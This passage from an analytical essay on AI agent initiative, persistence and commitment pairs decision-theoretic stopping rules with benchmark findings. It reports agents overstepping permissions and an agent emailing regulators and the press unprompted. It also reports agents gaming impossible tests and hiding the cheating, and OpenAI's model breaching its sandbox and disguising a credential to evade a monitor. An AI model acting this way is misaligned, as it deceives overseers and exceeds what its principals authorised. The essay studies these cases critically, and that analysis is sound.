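The thresholds are reliable only if the agent estimates *p* accurately. An agent's estimates are well calibrated if, for example, the principal wants the action in 90% of the cases where the agent puts the probability at 90%. Suppose an agent estimates 0.95 and goes ahead, but people want such repairs only 80% of the time. The expected damage is 20 × 0.2, or 4, which is twice the cost of asking. For the payment file, suppose the agent estimates 0.995 and the true figure is 0.95. The error is much smaller, but the expected damage is now 10, while the cost of asking is 2. Overconfidence matters most where mistakes do the most damage, and sensible designers give agents little practice in those cases.

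*PRISM* (2026) updates Horvitz's rule for language-model agents. The agent makes calibrated estimates of whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it. It then compares the chance of acceptance with a threshold that depends on the need and on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. It uses slower reasoning that takes more compute only for cases close to the threshold, where a better estimate could change the decision. In the paper's experiments, this method reduced false alarms without missing more occasions when help was welcome.

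Each question also becomes more of a burden as the number of questions before it grows. One interruption may be a loss of 2 to the programmer, but the twentieth of the morning may be a loss of 5. At 5, the agent should ask only when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.75. The range narrows from both ends, so an agent with a weary principal should leave more things alone and also do more things without checking. Once the loss from a question exceeds about 6.7, asking is never the best choice. Much the same happens when the principal cannot be reached. If the programmer has gone home for the weekend, a question on Friday evening may hold up the work until Monday.

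An agent that evaluates each question separately will miss that questions worth asking individually can together make it unbearable. Timing helps a little. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before turning to the calendar, and found that they took longer over longer messages, though not in direct proportion. LookOut therefore waited longer before making an offer when the message was longer. It withdrew offers that the user ignored.

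The most serious limitation of Horvitz's values is that they measure only what outcomes are worth to the user. The charity director who would happily approve a false appeal wants it sent, so *p* is close to 1 and, by Horvitz's values, the agent should send it without asking. Designers could subtract the donors' losses from the value of acting, but they would then have to decide how much a stranger's loss counts, which is a moral question that no estimate of the principal's wishes can answer.

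If a lack of authorisation only counts as a penalty when an agent weighs its options, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, criticises earlier surveys for neglecting authorisation as a hard constraint, which rules out unauthorised actions before any weighing begins. This seems right for most agents. It protects the principal's say over the agent, but it doesn't protect strangers when the principal has authorised something harmful.

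### Do agents know when to help?

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of initiative in language models. They recorded people's computer activity, including typing, mouse movements and web browsing, during coding, writing and daily life, and used the records to make a test set of 233 events. After each event, a model could propose a task or stay silent. A second model, trained to imitate human judgements, decided whether the user would have accepted the proposal. It agreed well with human annotators on a small separate test.

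OpenAI's GPT-4o detected 98% of the occasions when help was wanted, but 52% of its proposals were unwanted. GPT-4o mini detected every occasion, but 65% of its proposals were unwanted. Claude 3 Sonnet detected only 27% of the occasions, and 63% of its proposals were unwanted. Training two small open models on synthetic examples reduced their share of unwanted proposals to about 50%.

An offer can be worth making even if users want it only about half the time. With the values in the table above, when *p* is 0.48, asking is worth 2.8 and acting is worth −5.6. The agents in this study proposed tasks and waited for approval, which is the right policy at that accuracy. If they had acted without asking, they would have done more harm than good.

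Some simple remedies had drawbacks. When Lu and colleagues let the judging model comment on GPT-4o's draft proposals, the unwanted share fell from 52% to 45%, but mostly because GPT-4o offered help less often. It now did so on only 57% of the occasions when help was wanted. Allowing up to three suggestions at a time reduced the unwanted share to 36%. This figure overstates the improvement, however, because a set of three counted as a success if the user would accept any one of them, even though the user would have to read all three.

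Much newer models make the same kind of mistake. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 400 scenarios set in simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet apps. At a given moment in a scenario, the model could search the user's files and databases. It then did nothing, alerted the user, prepared something for later, or took an action with outside effects. Twenty human annotators judged 8,000 of these responses and accepted doing nothing when the situation called for it.

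The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 73% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 70%. The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and 61% of these were premature, excessive or both. Wrongly doing nothing was much rarer, at under 3% of all responses. Part of this imbalance may come from the design, since Pei and colleagues deliberately included moments when it was too early to step in, and the scenarios do not show how often such moments occur in ordinary life. But the models could have stayed silent at each of those moments, and several almost never did. Qwen 3.8 27B stayed silent in only 0.4% of its responses. It made no errors of inaction, but the annotators accepted only 55% of what it did.

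Extra eagerness can have a downside, as a comparison of two Google models shows. At the same 623 moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Acceptable interventions were 6 points more common with Pro, but acceptable silence was 21 points less common. The models differ in other ways too, so eagerness may not explain the whole gap.

Annotators accepted 59% of the alerts that models sent after reading something relevant in the user's files or databases, compared with 41% when the models had read nothing there. The difference shrank to about 9 points when Pei and colleagues compared alerts at the same moments and allowed for differences between models. Looking something up requires nothing from the user, so it is usually worth trying before asking a question. Even when it rightly did nothing, Gemini 3.8 Flash had first run nearly 17 commands on average.

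Models sometimes read the relevant evidence and still overstepped. In one family scenario, the user's stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning. The annotator marked these additions as excessive, though they would look considerate to anyone who didn't know about the permission.

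*HALO* tests each moment in isolation, so its results don't show how people react to the tenth alert of the day. The annotators also had similar backgrounds, and what they found intrusive might suit someone else. Both limits would matter to a company deciding how much initiative to give a real assistant.

### Do coding agents ask when a task is vague?

A vague request also calls for initiative, even though the principal has already asked for something, because the agent has to notice what is missing. In this case, *p* is the probability that the agent's guess about the missing detail is right.

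In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 500 real software problems whose descriptions human reviewers had judged sufficient. They used GPT-4o to write vaguer versions, mostly by cutting code and error messages. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered questions using only the full description.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions about vague task descriptions, every model did better, by up to 74% compared with working from the same descriptions without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. Because the agents had to ask, these results don't show whether they would ask on their own.

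A further experiment tested this by giving each agent either the full or the vague description and letting it ask questions. The neutral instructions said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success. The table shows the percentage of full descriptions on which the agent asked a question (needless) and the percentage of vague ones on which it didn't (missed).

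| Model | Neutral: needless | Neutral: missed | Strong: needless | Strong: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 44 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 81 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0 | 97 | 6 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30 | 31 | 4 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 57 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Under strong encouragement, Llama's missed questions fell from 57% to 6%, but it was then asking about 93% of the full descriptions and 94% of the vague ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. The encouragement had lowered its threshold for asking without improving its estimate of *p*. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, asked about 82% of the vague descriptions and only 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it.

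The quality of the questions also varied. In the compulsory conversations, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they obtained nearly the same amount of information. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and asked only about what it could not find in it. DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details that a user was unlikely to know. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked three questions for every problem.

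Two features of the experiment probably make asking look better than it is. The vague descriptions were vaguer than most real ones, and the simulated user never got annoyed. On the other hand, the experiment counted only questions from an agent's first three turns, so an agent that discovered a gap later got no credit for asking then.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions helps agents on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks come from real commissions on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, with no limit on the length of the conversation, then builds the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask anything, 49% after talking to the client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 39% to 71%. With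 gains that large, guessing would be the better choice only if asking had extreme drawbacks. However, the agents were instructed to clarify important details, so the results don't measure how readily a model asks without being told to.

Neither model got everything it needed by asking. When Li and colleagues quizzed nine models on requirements that the client had fully explained, the models still got between 3% and 6% of them wrong. Asking early seems to suit this kind of work, since an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the original conversations between clients and freelancers.

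Developers can train agents to judge better when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to clarify, which asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 84% of all cases, both vague and clear. Agents using other methods asked nearly as often but judged less well. Developers can also train agents in what to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, then uses the results to decide which questions to reward.

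Agents did too much in *HALO* and asked too few questions in *Ambig-SWE*, and these failures may be related. An agent that guesses at missing information and starts writing code has also gone ahead without finding out what its principal wants. The studies used different models and very different tasks, so the connection is only suggestive.

### Reporting wrongdoing unasked

An agent may also act on its own moral judgement, knowing that its principal would object. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company. While looking into a simulated user's simple question, which had little to do with fraud, the model found documents suggesting that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial and destroy the original data. Before the user could respond, it emailed a summary to the US Food and Drug Administration and another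 federal office, with copies to the Securities and Exchange Commission and a news organisation.

The model's instructions were to act boldly in service of its values and to follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. Whether they authorised the email depends on whether we go by what principals type or by what they would endorse. Read literally, the instructions cover the email, just as "raise our donations" covers the false appeal, but the company would certainly have objected to it.

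VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* reported the angry public reaction. Anthropic said the behaviour appeared only in tests that gave the model extensive access to tools and special instructions to take initiative. But the system card also mentions similar, somewhat less extreme actions under subtler instructions.

Anthropic also counted surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted, a category that includes more than reporting. In 414 test conversations, a classifier found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 could easily be chance, but the difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 probably isn't. Those last two models came out at the same time, so such actions were not simply becoming more common with each new generation. The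 totals are a poor guide to everyday use, because the testers chose many of the situations to provoke bad behaviour.

There is a serious case for letting AI agents report wrongdoing. People would admire a human analyst who exposed a plan to hide deaths in a drug trial. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that designers cannot write rules for every situation, so an agent sometimes has to break one. They also point out that companies know far more about their products than users do. For example, studies of website consent banners found that sites collected data without consent despite clear regulation. Software inside the system could detect this and raise an alarm. One could add that a large fraud used to need many employees, any of whom might talk, so replacing them with software that never reports anything makes fraud less likely to be exposed.

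The strongest argument against intervening is that an agent usually knows little about the situation. It sees the documents somebody has given it and can't check privately with a colleague in another department. The documents may be incomplete, fictional, part of a test, or forged by someone who wants a rival investigated. Anthropic said that such intervention was perhaps appropriate in principle but could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

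When serious fraud is rare, even an accurate agent can make more false reports than justified ones. Suppose that one in 10,000 business conversations contains real evidence of serious fraud, and that an agent reports 90% of those and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. In a million conversations, it will make 90 justified reports and about 1,000 false ones. A human employee with the same error rate would make perhaps one false accusation in a career, but a popular model has a million conversations very quickly. Each false report may start an investigation of an innocent person.

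Privacy is another reason for caution. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work in which a smart house calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, and they favour a very high degree of privacy at home. They also note that liability for a wrongful report is unsettled. European Union law protects human whistleblowers, but it's unclear whether it protects an engineer who builds a machine that reports.

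They propose letting AI agents report wrongdoing, but only through authorised channels, and someone would check each report before acting on it. Reports would normally go first to a company's internal compliance office, and to an independent auditor or regulator only in urgent cases or if the internal route had failed. The word "whistleblowing" would cover only reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the agent. Disclosures about a user would be allowed only under much stricter exceptions to confidentiality, like those that apply to doctors. Claude Opus 4's email would not have qualified, because nobody had set up email as a reporting channel and the scheme does not include the press as a recipient.

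This arrangement keeps most of the benefit and is better than leaving the decision to an agent's conscience. It also gives the agent something like the option of asking first, which it otherwise lacks when the person it would ask may be the one committing the fraud. An agent without such a channel can still tell the user what it has found and decline to continue, which risks much less harm if it has misread the documents. Urgent cases are harder. In the simulated company, the agent had reason to hurry because executives planned to destroy the data on 14 November, but it knew of this plan only from the same documents it could not verify.

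## Persistence and giving up

If the coding agent makes its repair and the test still fails, it could look for a different cause, go back to the programmer, or undo the repair and make it again. The last option is only repetition, though it can look like persistence in a log because the number of attempts keeps rising. Trying the same repair on the same problem will nearly always fail again, but rerunning the test makes sense if the network dropped halfway through. A persistent agent uses each failure to rule something out and changes its approach accordingly. It can also stop when it has no approach left that is worth trying.

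Giving up at the first setback is bad, but stopping early and claiming the work is done is worse. The programmer can take over if the agent admits that a test still fails, whereas a false claim of success may hide the problem until a customer runs into it. At the other extreme, obstinacy includes putting in more effort than the goal justifies, such as spending three days and £2,000 of computing on a test that the programmer would have been happy to delete.

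In *Intellectual Perseverance*, the philosopher Heather Battaly describes a similar pair of vices in people trying to find something out. She calls the deficiency capitulation and the excess recalcitrance. She denies that perseverance is always a virtue, and thinks that more than one thing can make it one. She also suggests that intellectual courage and self-control are types of perseverance, which makes sense if fear and temptation are obstacles like any other. An AI agent's obstacles are usually more mundane, such as a missing file or a test that nothing can pass, so it is easier to calculate when the agent should stop.

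### A rule for stopping

The coding agent may not know whether it can repair the test, since the fault might be in a library it has no permission to edit. Let *q* be the probability that the task is solvable. If it is, each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, regardless of how earlier attempts went. Success is worth *V* to the programmer, and each attempt costs her *c*.

Every failure is some evidence that the task is unsolvable, because attempts at unsolvable tasks always fail and attempts at solvable ones only sometimes do. The odds of solvability start at *q*/(1 − *q*). A failure has probability 1 − *s* if the task is solvable and probability 1 if it is not, so by Bayes' theorem each failure multiplies the odds by 1 − *s*. After *n* failures, the odds are

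*q*/(1 − *q*) × (1 − *s*)ⁿ

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the updated probability that the task is solvable, *p*. The next attempt succeeds with probability *p* × *s*, so the agent should make it as long as

*p* × *s* × *V* > *c*

Suppose *q* is 0.8, *s* is 0.3, *V* is 100 and *c* is 5. The odds start at 4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.7.

| Failures so far | Odds that the task is solvable | Probability that it is solvable | Expected gain from another attempt |
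|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.66 | 19.9 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 4.2 |

After eight failures, another attempt has an expected gain of 5.6, which exceeds its cost of 5. After nine, the expected gain is 4.2, so the agent stops. The agent only needs to consider the next attempt, because each failure lowers the expected gain from trying again.

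After the fourth failure, the task is more likely to be unsolvable than solvable, but the agent is still right to make five more attempts. Persisting with a task that is probably unsolvable is therefore not obstinate in itself. An agent that follows the rule will abandon only about 4% of the solvable tasks it takes on.

A more skilful agent should often give up sooner, because its failures are stronger evidence that the task is impossible. If *s* is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the agent should stop after 5 failures instead of 9. If *s* is 0.1, it should stop after 14. If *s* is 0.05, it should not start, because its first attempt has an expected gain of 4 and a cost of 5. With *s* at 0.3, making the value of success, *V*, ten times as large moves the stopping point only from 9 failures to 16.

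Overconfidence does more damage. If the agent puts *q* at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.8, it will stop after 18 failures instead of 9, so it makes nine more useless attempts on each unsolvable task. *CaRT* (2025), which trains agents to judge when they have enough information to act, cites earlier findings that good stopping depends on accurate estimates of value. Language models are poor at estimating what lies ahead, so the method trains them on counterfactual examples and has them reason explicitly about whether to stop.

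The rule assumes that *s* stays the same across attempts. If the agent only repeats itself, *s* drops almost to zero after the first failure, and the agent should stop there. If it learns from its failures, *s* may rise, and looking only one attempt ahead can make it stop too soon. For example, a first attempt might be certain to fail but produce an error log that gives a second attempt a 90% chance of success if the task is solvable. Judged alone, the first attempt loses 5. Together, the two attempts have an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72, or 62 after subtracting 5 for each attempt. Much debugging and most research is like this, so the agent has to include what it will learn from an attempt in the attempt's value.

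### Whose costs count

Suppose each attempt also ties up a shared test server, and the delay costs the programmer's colleagues 10, bringing the total cost of each attempt to 15. The expected gain from another attempt is 17.4 after three failures but 14.7 after four, so an agent that counts everyone's costs stops after four failures instead of nine.

Stopping after four failures abandons 24% of solvable tasks. On average, this leaves the programmer about 8 worse off per task and her colleagues about 15 better off. An agent's principal can therefore admire persistence that everyone else considers obstinate. Two agents could agree exactly on the chance of success and still disagree about making a fifth attempt because only one of them counts the colleagues' time, and more evidence about the task would not settle the disagreement.

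Delays on a server do little harm, and the company could solve the problem by charging each team for the time it uses. The programmer's own cost would then be 15, and an agent that considered only her interests would stop at the right point. Charging doesn't work when the agent deals with outsiders. If the charity's fundraising agent keeps writing to a donor who hasn't replied, the charity pays almost nothing for the ninth email, and the donor can't charge the charity for receiving it.

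AI agents make this problem worse because their attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs the principal 0.05 instead of 5, an agent that considers only her interests will stop after 22 failures. An agent that also counts a cost of 10 to other people should stop after 6. Cheaper computing widens the gap because it lowers the principal's costs but not the value of other people's time.

### Grit

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, try to explain why some people keep going with a difficult goal while others, with the same talent and luck, give up. They don't think willpower is the whole answer. A graduate student who leaves academia after several journal rejections may have concluded that she is unlikely to succeed, rather than yielded to temptation. The rejections are real evidence for that conclusion, so grit must involve some resistance to such evidence, which sounds irrational.

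Morton and Paul reply that evidence about a distant goal seldom supports only one reasonable conclusion. People differ in how much evidence they need before they change their minds. Several of these standards can be reasonable, and practical considerations may favour one over another. Hard projects usually go through bad patches, so someone committed to such a project does better if she requires stronger evidence before lowering her expectations.

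Suppose a student is choosing between English, physics and political science. Before she decides, one disastrous English paper may be enough to rule out English. After she has chosen physics, one bad exam should not convince her that she can't do it. She still takes the exam as a sign that she needs to study differently, and she keeps count of her bad results. If they mount up, at some point she should lower her expectations sharply.

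Morton and Paul don't defend every kind of optimism. Their counterexample is an adult who has repeatedly tried and failed to run a mile in under ten minutes, and who resolves to become a world-class runner. Her resolution does not make it reasonable to expect success, because she already had overwhelming evidence that she would fail, and the higher standard does not apply to evidence she had before she made the resolution.

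In the stopping rule, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.7. Morton and Paul's student instead keeps her estimate roughly where it was for several failures and then lowers it. The rule allows some of this leeway, because nobody knows *q* exactly. If any estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 is reasonable, so is any stopping point from 7 failures to 11. But the rule doesn't allow for the idea that committing to a task should change how much a later failure counts. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), a reply to Morton and Paul, questions how deliberation before a commitment is supposed to fit with deliberation after it. If the student knew in advance that she would discount a bad physics exam, it is not obvious why she should take a bad English paper so seriously.

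Their case for inertia depends partly on human psychology. Even a temporary loss of confidence can make further effort seem pointless, and someone who quits during a bad week may never come back. An AI agent can have a similar problem simply because its estimates are noisy. Suppose it reconsiders its chances at 20 points in a long job, with a 5% chance each time of wrongly judging the job hopeless. If the errors are independent and it quits at the first such judgement, it will abandon 64% of the jobs it should have finished. If it waits for two hopeless judgements in a row, it will abandon fewer than 5%. The second policy gives the agent something like grit without making any single estimate more optimistic.

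Morton and Paul's argument applies only to the person doing the work. An impartial observer doesn't have to guard against despair, and so has no such reason to discount the student's failures. A principal watching an agent fail is usually more like that observer than the student. This is a reason to let the principal, or a program acting for her, set the limit on attempts, even if the agent itself tends to carry on.

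Morton and Paul also think that whether someone should be gritty depends on her circumstances. Grit suits people who can recover from failure. A student from a poor family who perseveres with a course and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to stay highly sensitive to early signs of trouble. The stopping rule partly captures this as a larger *c*. Morton and Paul add that life in severe scarcity is less predictable, which makes the original estimate of success less trustworthy. An agent working on a database that a hospital is using differs from one working on a copy in the same two ways, because failure would do more harm and its estimate of success is less reliable.

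### Stopping too soon

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how language models divide their effort between reasoning about a problem and testing their ideas. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and examined about 4,000 records of the agents' work. One pattern was "premature disengagement", in which an agent ends a task based on its own predictions. It may give up because it expects to fail, or hand over a list of steps it has never tried.

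Another language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored each record from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the outside world. It had no information about whether the agent had solved the problem. Four experts scored 20 of the records by hand, and their scores agreed well with Claude's. The tested models with higher average scores solved fewer problems. Each extra point was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the share of problems solved among models trained to reason at length, and about 16 among the others.

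Selecting for low scores also seemed to help. OpenAI's o1 model, set to low reasoning effort, solved 21% of the problems. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice and kept the attempt with the lower score, it solved 27.3%. That was close to the 29.1% it solved on high effort, and the two runs cost $800 instead of $1,400.

These results are weaker evidence about giving up than they first appear. The score combines premature disengagement with endless planning and with issuing several actions at once without waiting for the results, so premature disengagement may account for little of the correlation. Poor understanding of the software may also cause a model both to solve fewer problems and to rely more on guesswork. The scoring instructions include, as an example of a perfect 0, an agent that keeps retrying similar configurations but waits for feedback each time, even though such an agent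 may only be repeating itself.

Much newer models still quit early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on 100 research tasks, describes a run in which Qwen 3.7 Max stopped after four turns (about 65 seconds). It wrote a hypothesis and said what would falsify it, then announced that it was ready for its next instruction before running any experiment. This is a clear mistake under the stopping rule, because the agent had not yet failed at anything. The model was at least open about stopping, so a person at the keyboard could have told it to continue. But the run was automatic and nobody was there, so a task the model could have carried out produced no result.

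### Recognising a hopeless task

An agent could sometimes tell at the start that it will fail at a task, without making repeated attempts. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested whether language models can do this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. As the puzzles got harder, the models' error rates rose steeply, but the models hardly ever declined to answer, even when the instructions encouraged them to admit that a puzzle was beyond them. The paper calls this "capability overreach" and then trains models to stop reasoning when it is futile.

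When an agent has access to tools, attempting the wrong task can do harm as well as waste time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of closely matched tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and hold back on the other. On average, the models were right 81% of the time when they should act but only 59% of the time when they should hold back. All 17 models were right on the same 36% of the "act" tasks, compared with 9% of the "abstain" tasks.

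Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, each handling both halves of a pair correctly about 59% of the time. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was not worse at abstaining than at acting. An overall score would hide this difference between the two, which might reasonably lead a hospital and a games company to choose different models. The pairs also prevent an agent from passing as cautious by declining everything, since it would get half of every pair wrong.

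### Tasks that cannot be done honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what agents do when no honest attempt can succeed. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a test requires a wrong answer, such as 2 + 2 = 5. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. An agent can pass only by violating the description, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

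Each version had 349 tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent works with tools on a large body of code, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, where it usually writes a single function. Agents had instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 nevertheless cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. A model can therefore look honest or incorrigible depending on the setting, so a single figure for its persistence would mean very little.

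Some of the cheating was ingenious. Faced with a test that required one value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created a kind of object that counts as equal to any text whatever. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had its program count how often the test had called it, and return a different answer the second time. These agents had given up on the programmer's problem but were still working hard on making the test pass. In a way they displayed both vices at once, an obstinate pursuit of the score and a readiness to pass off unfinished work as done. (Training that rewards passed tests could encourage this.)

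An agent that has read the tests for a conflicting task can tell that *q* is zero, so no attempt is worth making. In the main experiments, the agent had instructions to stop, but the software kept reporting failed tests and prompting it for more submissions until it passed or ran out of turns. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average success rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and their average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

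Zhong and colleagues then let agents end a run by submitting a set phrase that flagged the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Performance on the solvable tasks fell only slightly. The exit had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so the lack of one does not explain all of the cheating. Still, a designer who gives an agent no acceptable way to fail should not be surprised when it cheats.

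Clear instructions reduced cheating much more on the smaller tasks. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% under a loose instruction to 1% under the strictest one. On the SWE-bench tasks, it fell only from 66% under a loose instruction to 54% under a strict one.

False success is also hard to detect. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 to check records of agents cheating on SWE-bench tasks, it caught between 57% and 65% of them. It missed one agent that wrote code contradicting the task and justified it by citing compatibility with older software, an explanation a busy programmer might well have accepted too.

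The benchmark has a flaw that affects the exact figures. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that reused the tasks, found that the altered test files were broken in about 16% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 19% of the conflicting ones. Zhong and colleagues had checked that each altered test failed both with the correct solution and with no changes at all. But some of the broken files would not compile, and a file that can't run fails in both cases, so it passes this check. The large differences between conditions probably hold, since every condition used the same tasks, but a gap of a few points between two models may not mean much.

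### Newer models on impossible tasks

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) ran five models on 20 impossible coding tasks, each under six combinations of conditions that included three levels of pressure. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its 120 runs, behaving no better than GPT-5. Yet in an separate part of the study, it never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. This resembles the fundraising agent that can identify a misleading email but sends it anyway. Across the models and levels of pressure, what a model said it would do was only weakly related to what it did, so asking a model whether it would cheat is evidently a poor way to find out. The estimate of this relationship is rough because the study covered few models and compared two different sets of tasks.

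Three models in the study cheated in a total of 264 runs, and they clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of these (27%). An explanation would have made much of the cheating fairly harmless. A programmer who reads "the test expects the wrong answer, so I wrote a special case to satisfy it" can quickly remove the special case and correct the test.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight coding models on 20 tasks and found that they fell into two groups. It reports that earlier complaints about cheating by Claude models no longer apply to recent ones, but this broad conclusion is based on only one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

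The two studies of coding also seem to disagree about difficulty. In *Coding or Cheating?*, more models tended to cheat on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Both findings could be right. A hard but possible task gives an agent a reason to cheat, because honest attempts keep failing. When every task is impossible, the agent always has that reason, so cheating depends on whether it understands the code well enough to cheat successfully, which is easier on an easy task.

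An agent can sometimes give up honestly on one part of a task and still complete the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which ran 17 experiments on ImpossibleBench problems with 20,111 agents, counted two responses as honest. An agent could write "ABORT" and report the faulty test, or it could solve the problem correctly and let that test fail. The second is usually more useful to the programmer if the agent also tells her about the test, because she gets working code as well as a warning.

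### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company's staff began using a much more persistent model. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Few people would want to train away that kind of persistence. But when the model ran into the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

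In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to publish them on a public website. The sandbox blocked this, and the model spent about an hour finding a weakness that let it through. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job.

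In another case, an automatic check stopped the model from using a login credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions to its problem. The model disguised the credential and tried again, writing openly that it was trying to get past the check. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

The stopping rule gives the wrong result here if the agent treats a blocked connection as one more failed attempt. Unlike a failed repair, which is evidence about how hard the task is, a sandbox restriction is evidence about what the principal has authorised, so an agent that meets one should return to the user even if it is sure that the next attempt will work. The earlier models did the right thing, but perhaps only because they gave up easily. Like the slowness of Foot's blind horse, their lack of persistence had been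 protecting their users from another defect, which OpenAI discovered when it made the models more persistent.

OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to build new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. Some of what looks like obstinacy may therefore be the model forgetting its instructions. If so, treating *c* as constant underestimates the risk of long runs, because each further attempt becomes riskier as the model forgets more.

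OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole course of a run instead of judging each action separately. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model could stop if it hadn't timed out.

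OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't say how often the problems occurred before or after the changes. The replayed situations also came from the kind of incident that had prompted the safeguards, so they were a fairly easy test. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often. Users who have dismissed many false alarms may check later ones less carefully.

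## Commitment and reconsideration

Suppose the programmer asks her agent to move the company's records from an old database to a new one, a job of about two days. The agent picks one of three workable methods and starts. Nothing has gone wrong by the first evening, but the agent comes across an article that recommends a different method. It can treat its choice of method as settled or as still open to question. This is a matter of commitment rather than persistence, because there is no obstacle to overcome.

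An agent can also be committed without being persistent, for instance if it sticks to one method all week but stops work whenever a command fails.

A fickle agent drops a good plan for one that is no better. An agent can also drift, moving away from its goal without ever deciding to change the goal. It might spend more and more time tidying the old database while still describing its job as moving the records. At the other extreme, a fixated agent is still moving records on the second day, although the company cancelled its contract for the new database that morning.

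### Why a limited agent needs settled plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) explains that agents need to settle some decisions in advance because deliberation takes time, and the moment for acting is often a bad time to start. An agent with unlimited time to think could instead compare all its options at every moment and choose the best. Real agents also have to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. For example, if an agent tells a colleague that it will move a database's records on Tuesday night, she can keep everyone off the database then, but this only helps if the agent doesn't reopen the question on Tuesday afternoon.

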